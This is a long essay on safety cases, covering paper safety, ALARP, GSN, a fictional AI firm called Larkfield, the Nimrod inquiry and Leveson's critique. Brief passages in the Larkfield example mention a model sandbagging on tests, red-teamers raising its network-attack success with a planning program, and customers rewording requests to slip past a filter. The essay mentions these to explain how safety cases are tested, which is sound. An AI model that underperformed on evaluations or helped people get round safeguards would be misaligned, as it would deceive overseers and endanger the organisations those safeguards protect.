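# Principles for substantive safety cases and risk management in AI development

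## What a safety case is and how it can exist on paper only

A safety case is a document that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should believe a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Usually the people who build or run the system write it, others review it, and whoever decides whether to license or release the system reads it first. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, offshore platforms and military aircraft have used safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers and some companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

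A team can write a safety case, satisfy the procedure that requires it, and leave the system exactly as dangerous as before. Safety engineers call this paper safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what the writers already believed. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) went further and called such documents "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security. He was the judge who had led the inquiry into a 2006 accident that killed all fourteen people aboard a British Nimrod aircraft, even though the aircraft had a safety case.

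### Claim, evidence and the argument between them

Suppose the owner of an office block claims that its lift will not fall if the cable snaps. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The evidence is the report of a test in which engineers cut a lift's cable and the emergency brake held. The argument is that this report supports the claim because the tested lift had the same brake, carried a full load and was moving at full speed when the cable was cut. If the engineers tested an empty lift, the claim could be false even though the report is accurate.

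*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024), a model argument about AI and hacking, calls this kind of step substitution: replacing a claim about the thing that matters with a claim about something similar that people can test. The other main step is decomposition, which splits a broad claim into narrower ones. A large safety case is a tree of such steps under a top-level claim, the overall statement that the case is meant to establish. Every step rests on an assumption, either that the similar thing is similar enough or that the narrower claims leave nothing out.

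Engineers often leave the argument out of a safety case. Kelly (2003) identified this as a common failing in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, based on his own reviews of safety cases and conversations with people who approve them. The documents contained hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how small failures combine into large ones) but little explanation of how those pages related to safety, so readers had to guess. Kelly concluded that a document could be called the Safety Case without containing a safety case.

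The claim must also specify the setting, because nobody can show that something is safe everywhere, not even a house brick, to use Kelly's example. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) adds that the claim must be about an outcome, namely that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a record of having followed good practice is not enough. The paper also puts the burden of proof on whoever writes the safety case, because reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe.

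It is harder to decide how exact the top-level claim should be. Buhl and colleagues sketch a numerical claim, that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. Goemans and colleagues prefer a claim in words, arguing that nobody can yet reliably measure frontier AI against such a number and that pretending otherwise would suggest a rigour the field lacks. They concede that words leave a lot of room for interpretation. Either form can allow paper safety, because nobody can refute a claim that the risk is "acceptably low", or that it is below one in ten million if no available test can measure risks close to that small.

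### Hazard, risk and the person who accepts what is left

Safety cases rely on the terms "hazard" and "risk", which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines for its new staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard does cause harm, together with a measure of that harm, and a statement of risk is incomplete without both. An AI model's skill at finding flaws in software is a hazard. The risk depends on how likely someone is to use that skill to break into a system and how much harm would result.

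Engineers first try to remove a hazard. If they cannot, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and the risk that remains is called the residual risk. Feakins and colleagues give an example from AI. Training data contain facts that are useful for making chemical or biological weapons, and the dataset is too large to clean completely, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds another safeguard, but some risk remains. The risk owner, the person with the authority to accept a residual risk, then decides whether to accept it or put more resources into reducing it, and is accountable for that decision.

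British law requires risks to be reduced until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, a test HSE traces to the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may stop only when the sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk. That is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since a measure can be obligatory even when the sacrifice outweighs the benefit. In HSE's deliberately extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. HSE also warns its staff that ALARP does not mean zero risk, because people will sometimes come to harm even when the test is met.

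In most industries an inspector can decide whether a company's precautions are sufficient by comparing them with established good practice. Frontier AI has little of that yet, and for new technologies HSE instead weighs the risk directly against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Feakins and colleagues point out that this gives strange results when the possible harm is an existential catastrophe, because even a negligible probability then seems to outweigh everything else. They offer ALARP as a solution, but it seems partial at best. HSE lets the permissible disproportion between sacrifice and risk grow with the size of the risk, so if the harm has no upper limit, the test alone can never establish that a company has done enough, and somebody has to judge that.

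### Two ways to draw an argument

Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so safety engineers often draw them as diagrams. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is the simpler of the two common notations. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, an outline by Adelard, the firm that developed the notation, describes three kinds of box. A claim might be "all identified hazards are adequately managed in the hazard log", an argument might be "argue by considering safety of subsystems", and the evidence box points to a report. Adelard makes the argument box optional where the reasoning is straightforward or the audience knows it well. Omitting it is sensible for experts in a mature field but riskier where the reasoning itself is in dispute.

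Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has more parts. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, maintains its reference document, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Rectangles contain goals, which are the claims. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how smaller goals add up to a larger one, and circles contain solutions, which refer to evidence. Three other symbols mark the context in which a goal holds, the author's justification for a step, and any assumption, which the standard defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Arrows may not form a loop, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly.

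A drawing like this makes gaps easier to spot if someone looks for them. SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN charts that were yards long and warned his audience of the "false comfort in complexity".

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Outsiders easily confuse a safety case with other documents that AI companies publish, such as a safety framework, which is a company-wide policy on how the developer will assess and manage severe risks. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. A safety case concerns one system in one use. Its author can draw on the framework, for instance by arguing that a model stays below every danger threshold the company has set, but Buhl and colleagues insist that the author must also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough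 to release.

A system card describes a single model and its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers the model's capabilities and a wide range of safety evaluations, which in Kelly's terms are mostly evidence. A risk report is closer to a safety case, because in it the developer assesses the overall risk of its current models and argues whether that risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for such reports and for external review, in which people outside the company examine the developer's argument. A written argument is needed when test results alone don't settle whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic had already begun to write reports on the narrower risk of sabotage by its models because, it said, ruling out one of its capability thresholds had become increasingly difficult and rested on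 more subjective judgement than it liked.

### One claim, written twice

Larkfield, an invented company, is about to sell access to a small language model. Its policy forbids releasing any model that helps a novice break into a business's computer network, so its staff have to show that this one does not.

In the paper-only version, the top-level claim is "The model poses no significant cyber risk." No result could contradict this claim, because nobody has defined "significant". The evidence is that the model scored 41% on a multiple-choice quiz about computer security and refused 97 out of 100 blunt requests to write a virus. Both figures are accurate, but neither test resembles the use in question, in which a person with no training and a free week asks follow-up questions, pastes in error messages and lets the model run code. The "Limitations" section reads "None identified". Larkfield's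 executives chose a release date on 2 March and announced it the next day. The head of safety signed the document on 11 March, when refusing would have meant withdrawing a product that customers had already ordered.

The substantive version begins with a clumsier claim that, unlike the first, can turn out to be false: "A person without security training who uses the model on the paid plan, with web browsing and code execution switched on, cannot get as far into an ordinary office network in five working days as a trained apprentice can without the model." The comparison with an apprentice comes from Goemans and colleagues, who ask whether a model lifts a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

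To test it, Larkfield builds a replica of an office network with six stages between the first foothold and the administrator's account. Thirty novices attack it with the model's help, while another thirty novices and fifteen apprentices use only a search engine. The median novice clears one stage with the search engine and two with the model, and the median apprentice clears four. Larkfield records that the model helps novices, though it does not bring them up to the apprentices' level. A novice might also hand the whole job to the model, so the testers let it attack the replica alone, and it clears three stages.

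Goemans and colleagues then list several doubts about their own template. Paid volunteers may try less hard than criminals. Testers under pressure to release the model may have picked tasks that it does badly. They may also have failed to draw out everything the model can do, or the model may have been sandbagging (performing below its ability on a test). Engineers use the word "defeater" for a doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

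Next, the draft goes to a red team, a group whose job is to attack the argument. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) sets out a procedure for the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team can reject a safety case before it reaches the decision-maker. Larkfield's red team does not report to the product's managers. On its ninth day, the team connects the model to a free program that lets it plan and try again when it fails. The model then completes five stages, so the claim is false.

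Larkfield postpones the release, withholds code execution from new customers and adds a filter against network attacks. The red team repeats its attack, and this time the model completes two stages. The company had been arguing that the model was incapable of the harm, but now it must argue that the safeguards prevent it. This raises new doubts, such as whether customers can word their requests to get past the filter. Developers of the strongest models already have to think about safeguards in this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, and the form for general use has extra safeguards against certain high-risk tasks in cybersecurity and biology.

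Some risk remains at Larkfield too. The chief operating officer, who has the power to stop the release, accepts it in writing on 20 April, on the condition that the company suspends access and reopens the safety case if anyone gets past the filter. The executives set a release date only after this acceptance.

Both of Larkfield's documents could use the same notation and run to the same length, and both end in a signature. To tell them apart, a reader has to ask four things:

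1. Does the evidence bear on the claim? An outsider can judge this only with a description of the tests as well as the scores.
2. Has anyone tried to refute it? The sign to look for is a record of what the challengers attempted and what they found, including the attempts that failed.
3. Can it change a decision? Dates help here, because a document that its authors finished after the announcement could hardly have altered it.
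4. Who answers if it is wrong? This takes the name of a person who had the authority to say no.

A safety case can be sound in one respect and deficient in another. An executive can sign off on a residual risk based only on a multiple-choice quiz, and a red team can refute the safety argument two weeks after the product has gone on sale, too late to inform the decision to release it.

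## From offshore oil to the Nimrod aircraft: how safety cases became paperwork, 1965 to 2009

### An argument instead of a rulebook

For most of the industrial era, British governments regulated dangerous work by writing rules. After an accident, officials worked out what had gone wrong and required every employer in that trade to take a specific precaution. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), a talk by an engineer at Adelard, describes two centuries of such law, in which lawmakers always reacted to the last accident and struggled to keep up with new technology. A rule about the thickness of boiler walls, for example, does not address the hazards of machines invented later.

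The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 set up a licensing regime that required them, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, a guide from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates Britain's military aircraft. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 then changed the law for workplaces in general by setting goals and leaving employers to decide how to meet them. The Act did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries adopted them to show that they complied.

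The Piper Alpha disaster did much to spread safety cases. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and the oil and gas fires that followed destroyed the North Sea production platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and his recommendations resulted in 1992 regulations that made safety cases compulsory offshore. Operators now have to show that they have identified their major accident hazards and reduced the risks to people as low as reasonably practicable. Stroud traces the original concept to Cullen's report, but if the 1965 Act counts, the concept is more than twenty years older.

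Cullen thought that the people who would suffer from a failure should organise safety. He described a safety case as how an operator "demonstrates to itself" that its activities are safe, and he wanted it to be part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. A company can obey rules without understanding why they exist, but to write a safety case, its engineers have to work out what could go wrong on their own platform, with its particular pipework and crew. They know things about that platform that no official does.

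The weakness of this arrangement is that the company writing the argument wants to conclude that the platform is safe, and has often already paid for the platform by the time it starts writing. The inspector has to judge whether the reasoning is sound, which takes more skill and more willingness to disagree than measuring a boiler wall against a rulebook.

Cullen also led the inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Witnesses told him about problems with safety cases on the railways, and Haddon-Cave later collected their evidence. One senior inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". A former inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen's findings began to appear in 2001, the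 same year that work started on a safety case for the Nimrod.

### Fuel, a hot pipe and no fire extinguisher

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter service with the RAF, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and exploded. A military Board of Inquiry investigated the physical cause. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, examined the broader causes in *The Nimrod Review*, which the government published on 28 October 2009.

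Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave blames three design changes made about a decade apart. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying very hot air. In about 1979 its successor company added an air-conditioning unit that drew on the duct, and in about 1989 it installed permanent equipment for refuelling in flight. As a result, fuel could reach pipes at around 400 degrees in a bay low in the fuselage. The crew could not get to that bay, which had no fire suppression system.

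The Board had found two likely sources of the fuel, an overflow during refuelling and a leaking pipe or coupling. Haddon-Cave had new evidence and thought the overflow more likely. If he was right, nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the valve through which the fuel escaped and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed, and that the crews had maintained and flown the aircraft correctly. A routine inspection for faulty parts would have found nothing. The danger came from how working parts were placed next to each other, which is the kind of danger a safety case is meant to identify. Haddon-Cave concluded that proper care in preparing the Nimrod's safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

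### Who signed for hazard H73

Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and its customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave described the work as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer, but his own Review had shown that the ministry's staff did part of it, including the part where they made the worst mistake.

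BAE's engineers had listed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, a fire at the cross-feed duct, as hazard H73 in their analysis. But they never assessed it properly, and they handed it over marked "Open" and "Unclassified", meaning unresolved and unrated. They left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified (the two groups overlap, since H73 was in both). For many of these hazards, BAE offered only a vague recommendation for further work.

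At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave their customer the impression that they had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately withheld how much work remained. The project team could have discovered this from BAE's reports but had not read them carefully, and QinetiQ had not read them at all. QinetiQ sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and later signed off the work. Haddon-Cave recalled that the handover and signing took place during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon".

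The project team then had to rate the risks that BAE had left over. Its leaders had put a relatively junior person in charge of the whole task without adequate supervision. The team rated H73 "Tolerable" when, in Haddon-Cave's view, it plainly was not. Around that time, in November 2004, a hot-air duct connected to the same air-conditioning unit burst on another Nimrod, XV227, which he thought should have been a "wake up call".

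His summary criticises ten people by their posts, eight of them for their part in the safety case.

### Errors that the crews could have corrected

The safety case contained false statements as well as gaps, and the Military Aviation Authority lists several. According to the safety case, the bay had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had neither. The document also stated that the cross-feed duct was used only during engine start, when crews in fact used it throughout the flight to supply the extra air conditioning. It relied on insulation around the hot pipes, but some sections had none, and elsewhere the insulation had gaps or was in poor condition. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the RAF had recorded about thirty such leaks a year in 1988 and by 2006 was seeing one a fortnight on operational aircraft.

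Listing a fire extinguisher that didn't exist was probably worse than leaving the entry blank. A blank may lead a reader to ask what belongs there, but a reader who believes the bay has a way to put out fires has a reason to move on to the next hazard. The authority also argues that a false safeguard discourages further thought.

These mistakes were obvious enough that an engineer who had worked on the pipes or a crew member who had flown with the air conditioning on could have corrected them. But BAE and the project team had not involved anyone at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base in Scotland, and very few people there knew that the safety case existed. Anyone who wanted full access had to use one particular computer terminal at BAE's site in Chadderton, in the north of England.

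### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave attributed all this to a belief that everyone involved shared. They thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and that the safety case just meant writing down what people already knew. This belief explains the lack of alarm better than laziness does, because people who are certain an aircraft is safe see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork.

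Thirty years of flying was some evidence that the Nimrod was safe, but the record included earlier losses, such as XW666, whose crew ditched it after a fire that nobody could suppress. The aircraft and its use had also changed. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, the RAF had been flying its Nimrods much harder since the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, and it kept extending their retirement date. The safety case relied on the Nimrod's past record to support a claim about the current aircraft, without arguing that the two were similar enough. People had also grown complacent about fuel leaks, treating them as normal because leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not ended in disaster.

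Financial pressure mattered too. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, records a 3% cut in the ministry's budget between 2000 and 2003 and a target for its logistics organisation to cut output costs by 20% over about five years. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had warned of the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Haddon-Cave concluded that business targets had displaced safety as the priority. He criticised ten people, including two successive heads of the logistics organisation.

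Haddon-Cave did not think the ministry was indifferent to safety, though an institution can care about safety and still accept a safety case that nobody has read. He called the coroner's remark about the ministry's "cavalier approach to safety" unjustified, and blamed structure, culture and procedure instead. This is a little hard to reconcile with his description of the safety case's production as "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". Perhaps he meant that description for the people who did the work rather than for the ministry as a whole.

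### What SHAPED fixes and what it leaves alone

Haddon-Cave's complaint went well beyond one aircraft. In a passage that Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes, he wrote that people had come to treat safety cases as a "vault" where they could deposit risks and forget about them. He listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, then six qualities that future ones should have, with the acronym SHAPED. He did not pair the qualities with the shortcomings, but most of the pairs are easy to see:

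| Quality | Failure that it answers |
|---|---|
| Succinct | Reports were long and repetitive, often to justify an invoice or to make a good thud on the desk. |
| Home-grown | Outside consultants wrote them, sometimes without ever having seen the aircraft type, while the people who flew and repaired it had little or no say. |
| Accessible | Staff on the front line could not get at them, as with the single terminal at Chadderton, so nobody used or updated them. |
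| Proportionate | Authors gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and the work cost more than the problem justified. |
| Easy to understand | The language was obscure. |
| Document-lite | For old aircraft, authors dug up decades of design paperwork and presented the pile as a safety case. |

The "home-grown" principle would have done the most to prevent the false statements about the duct and the fire system. To support it, Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry stop outsourcing safety cases and give front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. The principle would not have been enough by itself, because the ministry's own team rated H73 tolerable.

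The acronym does not clearly address four of the twelve shortcomings he listed. Authors wrote safety cases merely to comply with the rules, described old aircraft as if they were new, and set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process and ignored the substance. A short, readable document written in-house can have all four faults and still assume that the aircraft is "safe anyway".

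### Leadership, independence, people and simplicity

Haddon-Cave also proposed four wider principles for military airworthiness as a whole, which cover some of what SHAPED leaves out. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* lists the recommendations that went with them, which give an idea of what each principle would mean in practice.

Haddon-Cave's principle of leadership was meant to address the years in which senior officers pursued savings and reorganisation while airworthiness slipped. He wanted the ministry to identify "duty holders", equivalent to risk owners, who would be responsible for airworthiness at three levels, from the top of each service down to the unit. Anyone who delegated authority over airworthiness was to do so in a letter stating that they remained responsible. This requirement addressed a problem in the Nimrod project team,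 whose leaders had passed the task down to a junior colleague.

QinetiQ's independence had been largely nominal. Haddon-Cave proposed an independent regulator, led by a senior officer, with a protected budget and offices well away from the organisations it regulated. Its own surveyors would audit those organisations in addition to their internal checks. The Military Aviation Authority opened on that model on 1 April 2010.

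The principle of people concerns competence. In his speech Haddon-Cave quoted a naval officer who regulated defence nuclear safety: "Safety is delivered by people, not paper". Haddon-Cave wanted chartered engineers with front-line experience in the more senior airworthiness engineering posts. He also wanted the ministry to work out what skills it needed to be an "intelligent customer", able to notice that a supplier had left 40% of the hazards open.

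The principle of simplicity extends the complaint about long and obscure safety cases to everything else staff had to read. He asked for regulations in plain language, fewer acronyms, shorter reports and less PowerPoint, because he thought slides lead an audience to watch rather than think. The way the Nimrod's safety case changed hands shows that this was more than a minor irritation.

### Risk cases, and why the ministry refused the name

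Haddon-Cave's most direct answer to the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" was to stop asking people to prove that an aircraft was safe. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", and defined one as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). He shared the concerns of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, who had pointed out that no system is absolutely safe. They thought a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled and show where they are not. Some papers on AI safety have since revived the term "risk case".

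The difference matters because an author who has to show that the Nimrod is safe can start with thirty years of flying and gather more evidence of the same kind. To show that its risks are controlled, the author must eventually reach H73 and write down what controls the fire. An honest answer would have been that the bay had no detector and no extinguisher. A careless author could still have listed a detector and extinguisher that did not exist, however, and the word "confirmation" in the definition leaves some room for authors to keep looking for evidence that supports their conclusion. The proposal would therefore have helped most where somebody was also checking the answers.

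In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, announced that the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued the same day, welcomed this and singled out the new approach to safety cases. The new name was among the four refusals. As the MAA External Audit Panel records, the ministry replied that people across defence and civilian industry used and understood the term "safety case", that a different one could cause confusion, and that it could achieve the intent without it. (It also declined to rename its "Director General Change" the "Director General Stability".)

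The ministry rejected the label "risk case" but kept most of the ideas behind it. It agreed to a single safety case for each type of aircraft, maintained throughout the aircraft's life, with front-line staff taking part, and it accepted the new definition for aviation. It made two substantive changes. Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own each risk case, but the ministry gave ownership to the duty holders and had the regulator audit them. This looks like an improvement, because a regulator that owned the argument would have been judging its own work, which is hard to reconcile with his principle of independence. The second change, letting manufacturers continue to supply the initial safety case for an aircraft's design, is more doubtful because a customer that lacks engineering skill is badly placed to challenge it.

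### After the reforms

When the audit panel checked progress in 2012, it found that the new regulations were in place and front-line staff were increasingly involved, but that the regulator had never been fully staffed. The panel did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter or more consistent, which would have been the most useful thing to learn.

The Military Aviation Authority acknowledges in its manual that safety cases were "all too often" just a store of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to the claim. Kelly had made much the same complaint in 2003. The authority's audits also found that staff poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case, especially while buying an aircraft and bringing it into service. The authority commissioned research from Niteworks, a partnership between the ministry, industry and academia. In 2016, Niteworks recommended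 that the regulations define safety cases as arguments maintained throughout an aircraft's life. The authority adopted that advice in its manual, but the manual still defines a safety case as an argument that an aircraft "is safe". It cites a 2017 issue of the defence standard for this definition, although Haddon-Cave had wanted those words replaced in the standard.

There is too little evidence to blame the refusal to adopt the new name, "Risk Case". No comparable air force adopted it, so there is no comparison to draw on, and authors could just as easily present evidence without an argument under that heading.

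In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave repeated his recommendations, including the one for risk cases, without giving an overall verdict on the reforms or mentioning that the ministry had turned down the name. He said the old regime "had lost its way", but he also called safety cases "invaluable" and said they were here to stay. He worried that they could become a "comfort blanket" for people who did not want to face the risks. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had given its inspectors a guide with an appendix on the Nimrod Review's list of shortcomings. Others doubted that better habits would be enough. Sujan et al. (2016) cite critics, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool at all.

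## Research on why safety documents fail to reduce risk, 2006 to 2024

### Kelly's seven kinds of bad safety case

Almost two years before the Nimrod Review, Tim Kelly published *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008) in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter. Kelly, an insider who had done much to develop GSN, described seven kinds of bad safety case.

The one he called the apologetic safety case starts from a product with a known fault that would cost too much to redesign. Its authors admit that some part doesn't quite work as intended, say that this is acceptable, and then look for a reason. Another kind, the "approximation to the truth", leaves out whatever is awkward. Its diagram might state that engineers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and refer the reader to the hazard log, where the position turns out to be a good deal messier. (Adelard's own sample claim about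 the hazard log is uncomfortably close to this.)

Some authors treat the finished document as the goal, which Kelly called the document-centric view. Others write what he called prescriptive safety cases, routine documents whose many details never form an argument. Safety case shelf-ware is a document that nobody opens again after it is filed. Kelly also complained of an imbalance of skills, since organisations had people who could write a safety case but often nobody who could challenge one. He warned of the illusion of pictures, in which a large coloured diagram makes people more confident than the argument justifies.

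Kelly drew this list from experience and did not count how often each kind occurs. The list is useful because the kinds need different remedies. Better access and regular updates would help with shelf-ware. An apologetic safety case could already be short, current and widely read, so fixing it would require someone with the power to order a redesign.

### What two readers found in three safety arguments

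In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tried to find out how common bad reasoning is in such arguments. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers independently read all three, marked each step they thought faulty, and then agreed on a joint list.

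The two readers' final list had 45 fallacies from three safety arguments. An argument for letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them had 29, and a preliminary study of European air traffic control as a whole had 14. A Swiss argument for burying radioactive waste in clay, which both readers found the most convincing, had 2.

A typical fault in the first of these was evidence that had little to do with the claim it was meant to support. The safety case claimed to have enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, and gave four supporting statements. Only one was relevant. The other three reported that somebody had specified various aspects of the training, which doesn't help in judging whether the training is good.

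Fifteen of the 29 fallacies were repetitions of a single inference, so the total is less damning than it looks. Counting that inference once reduces the total to about fifteen.

The air traffic study argued that the airspace would be safe if each region was safe, without considering how controllers hand aircraft over from one region to the next. Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition. The Nimrod accident shows why interactions between parts matter, since the valve and the hot duct were both working as designed.

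Only four of the 29 fallacies appear on both readers' lists, partly because one reader stopped marking the repeated inference after a few instances. Each reader also found two ambiguous passages in that safety case, with no overlap. A company that gives its safety case to one careful reviewer should therefore expect that person to miss problems that another would catch.

The researchers studied only three arguments, which they had picked for readability, and two were preliminary. They judged the form of the arguments rather than the safety of the systems, so the results cannot show that fallacies lead to accidents.

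They then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for engineers with no training in logic. One entry is arguing from ignorance, as when an author states that no other hazards exist because nobody has evidence of any, without describing a search for them. Larkfield's "None identified" is the same mistake. They left out wishful thinking because it is very unlikely to appear explicitly in a safety argument. They are surely right about that, but a reviewer using the list could then miss the problem altogether, because an author who wants a particular conclusion can reach it by valid steps from carefully chosen evidence.

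### Leveson's objection and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, thinks this is what usually happens. She advised the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill while many people were suggesting that the United States adopt safety cases offshore. She read everything she could find on them and opposed the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

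Her main objection is confirmation bias. In her slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people interpret evidence in a way that confirms the goal they have set themselves. If the goal is to prove that a system is safe, they will concentrate on the evidence that it is, and there is "always a way to argue that something is safe". Hobbs (2015) wrote in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

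Leveson says analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe. An engineer who has to show that the Nimrod's fuel couplings are reliable can cite the safety case's optimistic estimate and stop there, but one who has to show that they will leak will check the RAF's own leak records, which contradict that estimate.

Many defenders of safety cases accept Leveson's rule. In *Safety Cases*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2014), who works for Adelard, agreed that trying and failing to falsify a claim is a good way to gain confidence in it. He added that Britain's nuclear regulator asks for checks, separate from the supplier's, that could in principle disprove the claim that a system is acceptable. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) likewise asks authors to consider why their system may be unsafe. Reviewers have since applied Leveson's rule to a safety case for an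 AI model.

The main disagreement is over what regulators should do. Leveson concluded that they should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety. She prefers prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator requires specific features or procedures based on past experience.

Peter Wilkinson, who had worked on the offshore safety-case regime at Britain's HSE after Piper Alpha, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agreed that confirmation bias is a problem, and said that this is why the British and Australian regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He also said that prescription does not remove the difficulty of showing that something is safe, because whoever writes the rules is in effect promising that a company which follows them will be safe, and somebody has to justify that promise. He argued that prescription works for American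 nuclear submarines because one organisation runs a fleet with only a few classes of boat, whereas offshore platforms differ in design, equipment and owner.

Leveson doubts that regulators can provide the challenge. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on the same mailing list, she wrote that reviewers have the same bias as authors, and that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument a company might offer. She recalled a European regulator who accepted probability calculations because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. He had no answer when she asked how they could then tell whether the calculations were reasonable.

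She also gave staffing figures. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had about 100 highly trained people to oversee 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations.

Supporters and critics of safety cases both start from the fact that developers know more than regulators. *Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) lists this "knowledge imbalance" as a reason to require safety cases, since the developer then has to explain what only it knows. Leveson sees the imbalance as a reason not to trust the resulting safety case. Kelly seems right that a regulator is better off with an explicit argument than without one, but only if it has people who can tell a good argument from a bad one. Wilkinson's defence therefore works for Britain and Australia if their inspectors are as good as he says, but it would not have worked for an American agency with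 one inspector for every 58 installations.

Others on the list wondered whether Leveson's alternative avoids the bias. In the same thread, Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft under prescriptive rules don't "suffer from it in spades". Leveson argued in the thread that a required process prevents the bias because a company that follows it cannot choose what to tell the regulator or leave out negative evidence. Two battery failures on a new airliner the previous year had given both of them reason to be less certain of their positions.

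### Probative blindness

On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire inside a Boeing 787 parked at Boston's airport. Nine days later, a battery failed on another 787 in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. In both aircraft, a short circuit in one cell had overheated the cells next to it.

GS Yuasa, the battery supplier, had tested the effects of a short circuit in November 2006 by driving a steel nail through a cell. From that one documented test, it concluded that a short circuit would not spread or start a fire. Thales, which designed the system around the battery, used the supplier's figures in its analysis. Boeing then estimated in its safety assessment that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but this happened twice in the first 52,000 hours.

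Boeing's reviewers and engineers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checked this work and did not find the faulty assumption. They were applying the prescriptive regime that Leveson treats as a model, and each was reading a conclusion that someone else had already endorsed. The case shows that reviewers can follow a required process and still inherit a mistaken belief. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and civil aviation is still very safe.

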